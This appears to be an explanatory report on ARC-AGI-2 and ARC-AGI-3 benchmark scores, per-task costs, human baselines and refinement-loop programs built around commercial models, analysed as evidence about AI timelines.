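# ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores and costs as evidence about AI timelines

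## What the ARC tests measure and what would make them a signpost

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI) is a series of AI tests made up of small visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started in 2024, now maintains the series. It released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The best AI systems began at a few percent or less on both newer tests and came near the maximum within about a year and a half, though the ARC-AGI-3 result depends heavily on the software that connects the model to the test.

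People cite these scores in arguments about AI timelines, which are estimates of when transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will arrive. How strong this evidence is depends on what the puzzles measure, and on whether scores rise early enough, and for the right reasons, to signal that transformative AI is coming.

### Skill and how a system comes by it

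Chollet (2019) designed the first ARC test because he objected to how AI researchers judged progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he criticised them for treating a system's victory over strong human players, at a task such as chess or a video game, as a step towards general intelligence. That inference is reasonable for a person, who has to learn chess with a mind that could have learned a good deal else. But a machine's developers can write their own knowledge of the game into it, or train it on so many examples that few situations are new to it. Chollet says that unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited data let developers "buy" skill in this way.

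One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance, allowing for how much those tasks differ from anything it has seen. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. In the formal version, an "intelligent system" writes a "skill program" for each task. For an ARC puzzle, the skill program is a procedure that turns the puzzle's input grids into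 its output grids, and the intelligent system is whatever worked out that procedure from the examples. Chollet does not consider the procedure itself intelligent, however well it performs.

A fair comparison between AI systems and people requires the same tasks, the same target level of skill, and roughly the same starting knowledge. ARC puzzles require only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge: an understanding that objects persist and that some things act towards goals, the ability to count small numbers, and basic geometry. They involve no language or other facts about the world.

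*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in dialogue form, grants that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet could agree, since he never claimed that his definition was the one true one. The test's narrowness matters more for timelines. His definition covers any task a person might learn, but the test covers only coloured grids, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that a test tied so tightly to one class of abstraction puzzle may measure aptitude at that class of puzzle.

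Whether success on the grids predicts success elsewhere is an empirical question. In 2019 Chollet listed it among the test's open weaknesses, writing, "Test validity is not established." He had reason to hope it would, because people's scores on similar IQ puzzles predict how they do on many other mental tasks. But his own point about chess weakens that argument, since a correlation among humans is weak evidence about machines that may reach the same answers in a different way.

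### One small puzzle

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* illustrates the format with a miniature task on two-by-two grids. In the first example, the input has one blue cell at the top left, and the output is all blue. In the second, the input has one yellow cell at the bottom left, and the output is all yellow. In the third, the input has one pink cell at the bottom left, and the output is all pink. The test input has one green cell at the bottom right, and the test-taker must produce the output.

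The answer is four green cells, because the unstated rule is to fill the grid with whatever colour appears in it. None of the examples uses green or starts with a coloured cell at the bottom right, so the test-taker can't copy an earlier answer. The test-taker also has to choose the size of the output grid. The output must match the answer exactly, so a grid with only three of the four cells green scores zero.

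On ARC-AGI-2 a test-taker gets two attempts at each test input (the 2019 rules allowed three). In its launch announcement, quoted in the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, ARC Prize said it allows two because some puzzles are ambiguous by design and it takes two guesses to settle which reading is right. Real tasks are much larger than the miniature, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and usually about three worked examples.

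### What changed between the versions

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly until 2024. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks by program search, trying combinations of simple grid operations until one fit the examples. By early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since then. Competition entries passed 50% later that year with test-time adaptation, a family of methods in which the system adjusts while it works on a task, either by searching through candidate solutions or by updating its own weights. In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model reached 76% at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task.

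The test had known flaws by then. When researchers pooled all the 2020 entries, they found that 49% of the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one of them, mostly by brute-force search. So nearly half of the test may have needed little of the reasoning Chollet wanted to test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two reasoning steps.

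For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept the format, removed the evaluation tasks that the 2020 programs had solved, and wrote puzzles that combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. In another, shapes stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of an outline. Some puzzles define their own symbols. For example, the number of holes in a rectangle can stand for a colour.

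People take roughly five to ten times as long on an ARC-AGI-2 task as on an ARC-AGI-1 task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third test, gives averages of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2. The earlier paper by Chollet and colleagues gives a lower ARC-AGI-2 average of 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds. It also treats AI scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, so a rise within that range carries little information.

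"Human level" on ARC-AGI-2 is also ambiguous. ARC Prize lists its human panel at 100% because at least two people solved each task, but no single person is known to have solved them all. The LessWrong post puts the average participant at 53% or lower on the tasks used to rank AI models, assuming that nine or ten people tried each one. That is probably too low. Chollet and colleagues report 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, or about seven per input, and using that number in the post's method gives roughly the 66% average they state. With either average, an AI system could pass the average participant long before it reached 100%.

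ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with short turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human.

### Hidden tasks and printed costs

A puzzle tests learning only if the test-taker has not seen it before, so ARC Prize keeps two thirds of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks unpublished.

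| ARC-AGI-2 set | Tasks | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Learning the format, training systems |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 120 | Companies whose models ARC Prize tests | Verified scores of commercial models |
| Private | 120 | A few trusted people | Final prize scoring |

The test set is called "semi-private" because commercial models run on other companies' computers. To test one, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles over the internet, and the company could in principle keep them. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain any data, but concedes that some leakage is possible. As a check, it tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. Keeping the puzzles secret helps prevent models from memorizing them, but it doesn't stop a developer from generating millions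 of similar puzzles and training on those.

A verified score is one that ARC Prize ran or checked itself. For commercial models, it comes from a single run. Each puzzle in a 120-task set is worth about 0.8 points, and chance in which puzzles were included can shift a mid-range score by four or five points, so it's unwise to read much into small differences.

ARC Prize reports a cost per task beside each score, calculated by dividing the run's cost at the provider's public prices by the number of tasks. *ARC-AGI-2*, its web page for the test, explains that a program with unlimited time and money would eventually solve the puzzles by trying everything, which would not be intelligence. ARC Prize also won't spend more than $10,000 on a run, or about $83 a task over 120 tasks. The o3 preview's best result, at $20,000 a task, would be far over that limit.

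Cost per task is a fairly loose measure of skill-acquisition efficiency. Chollet's definition is mainly about how much knowledge and practice a system needs, and cost per task leaves out everything the developer spent on training. A company could pay heavily to train a model on grid puzzles and then report a low cost per task, which is close to the "buying" of skill that Chollet objected to. The figure also drops whenever a provider cuts its prices. The human figure partly depends on how the study paid people. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* gives $17 a task for the human panel at launch, and participants received $115 to $150 for turning up plus $5 for each task they solved.

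### Why the scores bear on timelines

The argument linking the ARC tests to AI timelines starts with how language models learn. Their weights change during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Chollet, quoted in ARC Prize's guide, describes these models as "basically frozen at inference time", meaning while they are in use. If general intelligence requires learning new things efficiently, then more data and computing power will make models more skilled without making them generally intelligent, and transformative AI will require a conceptual breakthrough. ARC Prize made this argument about its own test under the heading "Scale is Not Enough", and called for new test-time methods or new kinds of system.

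Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, so people who hold this view tend towards long timelines. They should expect scores to stay flat as models grow, and a score that climbs with each ordinary product release is evidence against their view.

How much a higher score should shorten timelines depends on why it rose. Timelines should shorten if scale was enough, or if there was a breakthrough, as ARC Prize believes there was in 2024 with test-time reasoning. They should stay about the same if developers raised the score without making models more generally capable, such as by training on many similar puzzles. The score alone cannot distinguish these cases. The claim that progress on ARC needs new ideas has also changed. In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues judged in *ARC Prize 2025* that the remaining accuracy gap on grid puzzles was mostly an engineering problem, but that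 the efficiency gap still needed new ideas. If they are right, forecasters should watch cost at least as closely as the score.

A leading indicator, or signpost, is a measurement that changes before the development it is supposed to announce, and does not change without it. Four questions follow for every ARC result:

1. Did the number move before the wider capability did?
2. Could it rise without that capability?
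3. Does it survive changes in how people measure it?
4. Did it give warning before saturation, the point at which the best scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates systems?

ARC-AGI-1 does unevenly on these criteria. It does best on timing. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, it was the only benchmark that precisely identified the arrival of reasoning in the leading models in late 2024, before AI coding tools took off. ARC Prize is assessing its own test here, and the dates need checking against other benchmarks. The 2020 programs showed that scores could rise without general ability, perhaps as far as 49%. Reported scores can also be ambiguous. "o3 on ARC-AGI-1" can mean 76% or 88% for the preview, depending on how much computation it used, or 53% for the version OpenAI later released, at its medium setting. The best score rose from about 34% in early 2024 to 88%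 by the end of that year, so a forecaster who waited for a steady climb had less than a year to change their mind.

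## Scores and costs of general models on ARC-AGI-2

General AI models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 95.8% in about nineteen months, from OpenAI's o3 in the spring of 2025 to its GPT-6.2 in November 2026. More than half of that gain came between mid-November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and February 2026, when its Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for much longer before it answers, scored 84.6%. A score in the fifties cost about $2 a task in December 2025, and by the end of July 2026 a higher score cost 4 cents a task.

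These scores are for models as their makers sell them. Outside developers, such as the startup Poetiq, have raised scores by building programs around the same models, usually at a much higher cost per task.

### The results by date

Most of the scores from June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of the scores ARC Prize has measured. The list doesn't include costs, so the table below has many dashes. The costs come mainly from ARC Prize's reports on individual models.

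| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best systems at launch | under 5% | – | Partly estimated |
| April–May 2025 | o3, medium effort (OpenAI) | 3.0% | – | Verified |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 17.6% | – | Developer-reported |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31% | $0.81 | Verified |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview (Google) | 45.1% | – | Unofficial preview |
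| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | $2.20 | Verified |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2, extra-high effort (OpenAI) | 52.9% | $1.90 | Verified |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 54.2% | – | Developer-reported |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 84.6% | – | Verified |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 85.0% | – | Developer-reported |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort (Anthropic) | 72.1% | $2.74 | Verified |
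| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.2% | – | Verified |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.5% | – | Verified |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | – | Verified |
| 31 July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 | Verified |
| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 84.6% | – | Verified |
| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 89.2% | – | Verified |
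| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.0% | – | Verified, and in OpenAI's own table |
| 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | – | Verified |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 94.2% | – | Verified |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | – | Verified |

The earliest scores are the lowest. According to a table compiled by the AI firm IntuitionLabs, no system on the public leaderboards of early 2025 scored above 5%. At least one early ARC-AGI-2 score, for an OpenAI model, is an estimate from partial testing, according to a footnote to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Its cost is based on the prices of another OpenAI model, o1-pro.

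The o3 score was measured at medium effort. ARC Prize tested o3 at low, medium and high effort in April 2025, but at high effort the model timed out or failed to answer on most puzzles, so ARC Prize left that run off the leaderboard. The score o3 could have reached with more time is unknown.

The preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think had the highest score in November 2025, about 45%, but ARC Prize treats preview results as unofficial. In its early December review of the year, ARC Prize therefore named Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%, as the top verified commercial model. A forecaster that week could have taken either figure as the highest score, depending on whether they counted previews.

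Developers' own figures look reliable where ARC Prize has checked them. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives ARC-AGI-2 scores for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three Anthropic models, and all five match ARC Prize's list to the decimal. However, OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which slightly favours lucky runs.

Third-party compilations need more care. GPT-5.5's 85.0% comes from There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools, which marks the score as self-reported. AI Stats, which collects benchmark results, gives useful release dates for late 2025. But it also lists GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Mini at 40% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, which can't be right if nothing scored above 5% at the time.

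### What a trend line would have predicted

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they stop at 100. A straight line from o3's 3.0% to GPT-5.2's 52.9% hits 100% in July 2026 and then keeps going. Forecasters often convert scores to log-odds instead:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction, so p / (1 − p) is the ratio of puzzles solved to puzzles failed, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Scores below 50% have negative log-odds, such as −1 for 27%. If a score rises slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top, its log-odds can follow a straight line, which is easy to extend.

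In May 2025 there was almost no basis for extrapolating a trend. The launch scores and o3's 3.0% were all below 5%, a range that Chollet and colleagues treat as noise. The natural forecast was that the score would still be about 3% at the end of 2026. Some readers took the gap between o3's 3% and the average person's 60% as strong evidence against artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years.

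A bolder forecaster could have assumed that ARC-AGI-2 scores would rise as fast as ARC-AGI-1 scores did in 2024, by far that benchmark's best year. The top ARC-AGI-1 score went from about 34% to 88% that year, a gain of 2.66 in log-odds. Adding 2.66 a year to o3's ARC-AGI-2 score (log-odds −3.48) gives 67% by mid-November 2026.

By the end of 2025, the forecaster could calculate a usable slope. GPT-5.2's score of 52.9% has log-odds of 0.12, so the log-odds had risen by 3.59 in the 233 days since ARC Prize published its o3 test, or about 0.47 a month. The next table extends both lines and compares them with the best score in the series at each date.

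| Date | Forecast from May 2025, at ARC-AGI-1's 2024 pace | Forecast from December 2025, at the pace since o3 | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026 | 21% | 75% | 84.6% |
| 9 July 2026 | 44% | 97% | 92.5% |
| 2 September 2026 | 54% | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| 17 November 2026 | 67% | 99.5% | 95.8% |

The December line was accurate on the most important date, when scores would reach 85%. It crosses that level on about 26 March 2026. Deep Think had come within half a puzzle of 85% in February, and OpenAI reported exactly 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April. The weak starting point makes little difference to this date. If o3's "true" score had been 1%, the line would cross 85% at the start of March, and if it had been 5%, in mid-April.

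A forecaster who used only the autumn scores would have overestimated the speed of progress. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and 23 days later GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%. A line through those two scores reaches 85% in late January. Adding more points between them meant mixing models from different companies at different effort settings, so there was no single correct slope.

After February the log-odds rose much more slowly, by about 0.16 a month through November, a third of the earlier rate. Part of the slowdown may be real, but log-odds are also unreliable near the maximum score on a small test. Going from 114 to 115 puzzles out of 120, the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, adds 0.19, while going from 60 to 61 adds only 0.03. And if even three or four puzzles are faulty or have a second defensible answer, the log-odds won't return to a straight line however much the models improve.

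ARC-AGI-2 gave good short-range warning to people who were already watching it in December 2025, but almost none to people who looked at it in May of that year. The test couldn't distinguish a model seven months away from scoring 50% from one decades away, because both would have scored within the noise. This seriously limits its value as a signpost, since people making plans around AI timelines want long-range forecasts.

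### Reasoning effort and the score-cost curve

Each score above depends on the model's effort setting, which developers let customers choose and often label with names such as low, medium, high and max. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for that text by the token (a word or piece of a word). A higher setting usually means more tokens, a higher score and a larger bill, so one model's results form a curve on a chart of score against cost.

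ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives a full set of prices for one model on ARC-AGI-2:

| Claude Opus 4.8 effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | none (timed out) | – |

The medium setting cost 71 cents more per task than low and scored 9.5 points higher, or about 8 cents per point gained. The high setting cost another 35 cents per task and scored 0.4 points higher than medium, a difference of half a puzzle that could easily be chance. On ARC-AGI-1, where the max setting did finish, it cost more than twice as much as high ($2.33 compared with $1.04) and scored half a point higher.

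Models differ in how much their scores rise with effort. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-priced Chinese model, scored 46.0% at low effort, 56.0% at high and 61.4% at max. Claude Opus 5 gained about two points between high and max, from 88.3% to 90.4%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes it as competitive with earlier leaders at slightly higher cost. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5% two weeks earlier.

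Extra tokens often don't improve the result on a particular puzzle. On one ARC-AGI-1 task that Chollet and colleagues examined, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, over 1,400 times as many. On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash even failed a few puzzles at max effort that it solved at high effort.

Besides reasoning for longer, a system can spend more money at test time by using a second model to grade its steps and backing up when they go wrong, or by running many attempts in parallel and taking a vote. ARC Prize observed in June 2025 that accuracy went up and efficiency went "way down" as developers combined these methods. It is therefore more useful to compare a system with those on the frontier of the chart, which no other system beats on both score and cost.

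Chollet and colleagues at ARC Prize wrote that log-linear scaling, where each equal gain in score requires multiplying the computation again, would not be enough to beat ARC-AGI-2. The flattening of Opus 4.8's curve fits that claim, since the gains from raising the effort on a fixed model do run out.

Between models, though, scores rose without such a large increase in cost. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% for $0.81 per task in November 2025, and a few months later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72% for $2.74. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about half as much for $2.20. Almost all of the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 came from work Anthropic did before the test, which the cost per task doesn't include.

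### How fast a fixed score became cheaper

Measuring a price decline properly means comparing the cost of the same score at two dates. GPT-5.2 is the best starting point because it has both a price and a mid-scale score. It scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task on 11 December 2025. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% at $0.04 per task on 31 July 2026. The price of scoring at least 52.9% therefore fell by a factor of at least 47 in 232 days.

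If the fall was steady, the price halved every six weeks:

halving time = 232 days × ln 2 / ln(1.90 / 0.04) ≈ 42 days

ARC Prize rounds costs to the cent, so a listed cost of 4 cents could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 cents. Across that range, the halving time is between 40 and 43 days. At that pace, the cost would fall more than 400-fold in a year. I would not extrapolate that far, because two data points can't show whether the decline was smooth or came from one company entering the market.

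The estimated rate of decline also depends on the starting point. Six days before GPT-5.2 came out, the cheapest verified way to reach its level was Poetiq's program, which scored 54% for $31 a task. From there to 4 cents is an almost 800-fold fall, with the price halving every 25 days. Starting instead from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% for $0.81, the fall is only 20-fold and the halving time is about two months. This second comparison understates the decline, because by July the 4 cents bought twice Gemini 3 Pro's score.

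ARC-AGI-1 shows how much a bad starting point can exaggerate a fall in price. The o3 preview scored 88% in late 2024 for an estimated $20,000 a task. About nineteen months later, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% for $0.02 a task, a million-fold drop. But a lower estimate puts the o3 preview at $4,500 a task, which would make the drop about 225,000-fold. Much of the early drop also came from OpenAI no longer running so many attempts in parallel, a very wasteful way to gain a few points.

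ARC Prize counts what a customer pays, so even the 47-fold fall combines cheaper hardware and better models with thinner profit margins and a switch from a premium American product to a budget Chinese one. Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort scored 62.2% at a cost of $1.68 only a few months before DeepSeek charged 4 cents for nearly the same score. Technology didn't improve 42-fold in that time, so the gap mostly reflects the difference between the two companies' prices.

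### The search for 85% at 42 cents

The competition for ARC-AGI-2 allows entrants $50 of computation for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each, and sets a target of 85%. No result with a published cost in the series above meets both the cost limit and the target, so the date when a general model first meets both is still open.

In July, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost far less than the price limit but scored 24 points below the target. Its successor in the same low-cost line scored 78.1% in October, about eight puzzles short of the target.

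The most likely candidate is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 89.2% on 2 September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, lists the model's price as $3.75 per million output tokens. On the company's own mix of tasks, the model used an average of 48,000 output tokens per task. If it used that many for each of the two attempts at an ARC puzzle, the output would cost $0.36, just under the $0.42 limit.

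That is a guess about a different kind of task, and the model could easily write more at the maximum effort setting. Google is also discounting the price until the end of the year, and a rise of about a sixth would push the estimate over $0.42. The same model could therefore meet the cost milestone now and miss it after the discount ends.

### Why forecasters need both the highest and the cheapest score

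The highest score shows whether any system can do the task. It improves before the cost of an adequate score falls, and it matters more to forecasters worried about the first system to have some ability, since a laboratory or government may pay almost anything for that ability. The lowest cost of an adequate score shows how many people could afford to use the ability. This cost is more relevant to transformative AI, because AI can't change an economy while each small task costs more than paying a person to do it.

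Gemini 3.7 Flash, a much lighter model from Google's cheaper line, scored 84.6% in August 2026. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was slow and expensive, had reached the same score only six months earlier. Speed and cost were therefore reasons for forecasters to discount Deep Think's result for only about half a year.

The scores of low-cost models also stay informative for longer than the top scores. From July to November 2026, the top score rose only from 92.5% to 95.8%, a gain of four puzzles. DeepSeek's low-cost line gained twenty puzzles between the end of July and mid-October, rising from 61.4% to 78.1%. The cost of a good score still distinguishes the leading models, although their top scores on ARC-AGI-2 no longer do.

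### When models reached human level

By mid-November 2026, no general model had reached human level by the standard of ARC Prize's leaderboard, which lists the human panel at 100%. That figure combines the results of hundreds of people who each saw a small part of the test, while GPT-6.2 attempted all 120 semi-private puzzles.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* points out that the matching label on ARC-AGI-1 refers instead to one person, who attempted all 100 private puzzles and scored 98%. People find ARC-AGI-2 much harder than ARC-AGI-1, but a reader who compares 98% with the 100% listed for ARC-AGI-2 might conclude that they find it slightly easier.

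ARC Prize has given 60% as the average score for an individual test-taker, though the LessWrong post says it's unclear which puzzles this covers. Chollet and colleagues report 66%. They also say that 75% of the people who attempted a typical test input in the final dataset solved it, but the large and easier public training set dominates that average.

The LessWrong post's lower figure of 53% relies on ARC Prize's statement that nine or ten people tried each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues later wrote that between two and ten people tried each puzzle, so the average could be nine or ten only if almost every puzzle reached the maximum. ARC Prize may have reported attempts as participants, since puzzles have nearly 1.4 test inputs on average, and seven attempts per input make about ten per puzzle.

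About 60% is therefore a reasonable figure for the average participant, with 53% and 66% as the plausible ends of the range. The choice within that range barely changes the date:

| Human reference | Score | When a general model passed it |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong estimate of the average participant | 53% | December 2025 |
| ARC Prize's average test-taker | 60% | By February 2026 |
| Average stated by Chollet and colleagues | 66% | By February 2026 |
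| Average over the whole final dataset | 75% | By February 2026 |
| Human panel | 100% | Not by mid-November 2026 |

The December date is uncertain because the scores were so close to the 53% average. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, and OpenAI reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Both differences are too small to be meaningful on a test of 120 puzzles. By February, the lead over every average was large enough that the small number of puzzles no longer mattered.

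The participants could probably have done better. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn the most by skipping puzzles that looked hard. They attempted an average of 33 test inputs each, which left less than three minutes per input. A patient person with several hours would be a higher standard than 60%, but nobody has published such a person's score on the full semi-private set.

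The LessWrong post considers two explanations for the low human average. The puzzles might be hard, or many of them might have several equally good answers, in which case picking the intended one is partly luck and even a perfect solver would score only about 50%. The models' later scores are strong evidence against widespread ambiguity, because a model couldn't get 95% right if half the puzzles were ambiguous, unless it had learned the puzzle writers' habits from many similar examples. In a comment on the Deep Think result, the post's author still predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%, but GPT-6.2 did so by one puzzle.

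Models became cheaper than people at about the same time as they passed the average human score. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task and failed nearly half of them, so each correct answer cost about $3.60. Human participants earned $5 for each correct answer. With their attendance fee included, and assuming they solved two thirds of what they tried, the human cost was between $10 and $12 per solved input.

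## Programs built around commercial models to raise ARC-AGI-2 scores

Outside developers, who can't retrain Gemini or GPT, can write programs that call the model many times on each puzzle, check its answers and prompt the model again. Between September 2025 and February 2026, four such programs scored 10 to 23 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the models they used. ARC Prize calls the main technique a refinement loop, in which a program repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback on its errors. ARC Prize expected AI companies to build these loops into their own products. If they did, the programs' scores may have been an early indication of how the next general models would score.

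### A refinement loop, step by step

Refinement works on ARC because each puzzle comes with solved examples. A program can test a rule on those without knowing the answer to the test input. In the miniature puzzle from the first section, a single blue, yellow or pink cell turns a two-by-two grid entirely that colour, and the test input has a green cell at the bottom right. A loop might go like this:

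1. **Propose.** The model suggests a rule, "paint every cell blue".
2. **Run.** The program applies the rule to the three examples. It gets the blue one right and every cell of the other two wrong.
3. **Return the errors.** The program sends the model its rule and the wrong grids, with the incorrect cells marked.
4. **Revise.** The model suggests "find the coloured cell in the left column and paint every cell that colour".
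5. **Stop.** The new rule reproduces all three examples, so the loop ends.
6. **Vote.** The program applies the rules from several such loops to the test input and submits the two most common answers.

The revised rule in step 4 is wrong because the green cell is in the right column. The loop can't detect this, since all three examples have their coloured cell on the left. Voting helps if most of the other loops found the real rule. Some systems skip the vote. For example, the AI company Imbue (2026) submits the two distinct answers whose rules scored best on the examples.

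The rule can also be written as code. ARC files store colours as digits, with 0 for an empty cell, so a correct program for this puzzle could fill the grid with the largest number in the input.

### Berman's English and Pang's Python

Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each wrote a program that calls xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly. Grok 4 scored 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself. Pang's program reached 26.0% on 1 September 2025, and Berman's reached 29.4% two weeks later.

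Berman's program, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, searches over rules written in plain English. Grok 4 first writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. The program then calls the model again to apply each set to the example inputs, and scores the results, with partial credit for correct cells. If no set is perfect, the program returns the best five to the model one at a time for revision, with their errors marked. If that fails too, it gives the model five of the best sets together and has it write five new ones that combine their strengths. The program tries at most 40 sets per puzzle.

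His 2024 program ran the same kind of search over Python functions, but he found that ARC-AGI-2 rules often turned into long, brittle code. But a computer runs Python exactly and almost for free, while checking an English rule requires a paid model call each time, and the model may misapply a good rule. Trelis says in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the English version was not possible with models weaker than Grok 4.

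Pang's program, described in his code repository *arc_agi*, still writes Python but saves its best function from each puzzle in a library, whereas Berman's program starts afresh on every puzzle. One pass through the 1,000 public training puzzles gave the library 538 functions. On a new puzzle, the program scores these functions on the examples, picks two with a bias towards high scorers, and shows them to Grok 4 along with their errors. Grok 4 writes five new functions in each of two rounds, or ten in all. By Pang's count, Berman's 2024 program needed up to 500 per puzzle.

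ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists $3,648 for Berman's run and $476 for Pang's, or $30.40 and $3.97 for each of the 120 puzzles. Berman paid nearly eight times as much to solve about four more puzzles, though Pang's figure probably leaves out the cost of building the library. Pang's reuse of earlier work is also closer to Chollet's idea of turning experience into skill.

### What Poetiq's extra points cost

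Poetiq announced its program on 20 November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize then verified that the program raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% at $0.81 a task to 54% at $31 ($30.57 before rounding). The cost of each added point was:

($30.57 − $0.81) / (54 − 31) ≈ $1.29 per task

The first 31 points had cost less than 3 cents each. Over the whole test, Poetiq's program cost about $3,570 more to run than the plain model and solved about 28 more puzzles, which comes to roughly $130 per extra puzzle. ARC Prize's human participants cost $10 to $12 per solved input.

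Scores also depend on how a developer spends the money. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) compares Poetiq's cost with that of the Gemini 3 Deep Think preview, which scored 45.1% at $77.16 a task. Poetiq scored nine points higher at 40% of that price. Puck reports that the company achieved this with six people in six months, on $40,000 of hardware.

The approach also worked with other models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Poetiq reported similar accuracy for about $60 a task. By 25 December it had switched to GPT-5.2 and reported 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 a task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% on the semi-private set at $1.90 a task. If the two sets are comparable, each added percentage point now cost under 28 cents per task. Poetiq had to adjust its prompt and code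 for the new model.

### Land's 29 attempts and three judges

On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% at $38.99 a task for a program by Johan Land, an independent researcher. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) writes that he mostly avoided refinement because passing hints from one attempt to the next made the attempts too alike. This matters on the hardest puzzles, where often only a few attempts find the right answer.

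His program instead makes up to 29 independent attempts at each test input. Eight work from text, ten from a picture of the grids and eleven by writing code. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of them, Gemini 3 makes seven and Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. Land draws the pictures slightly distorted because sharp ones worked worse, possibly because they led the models to read the grid cell by cell.

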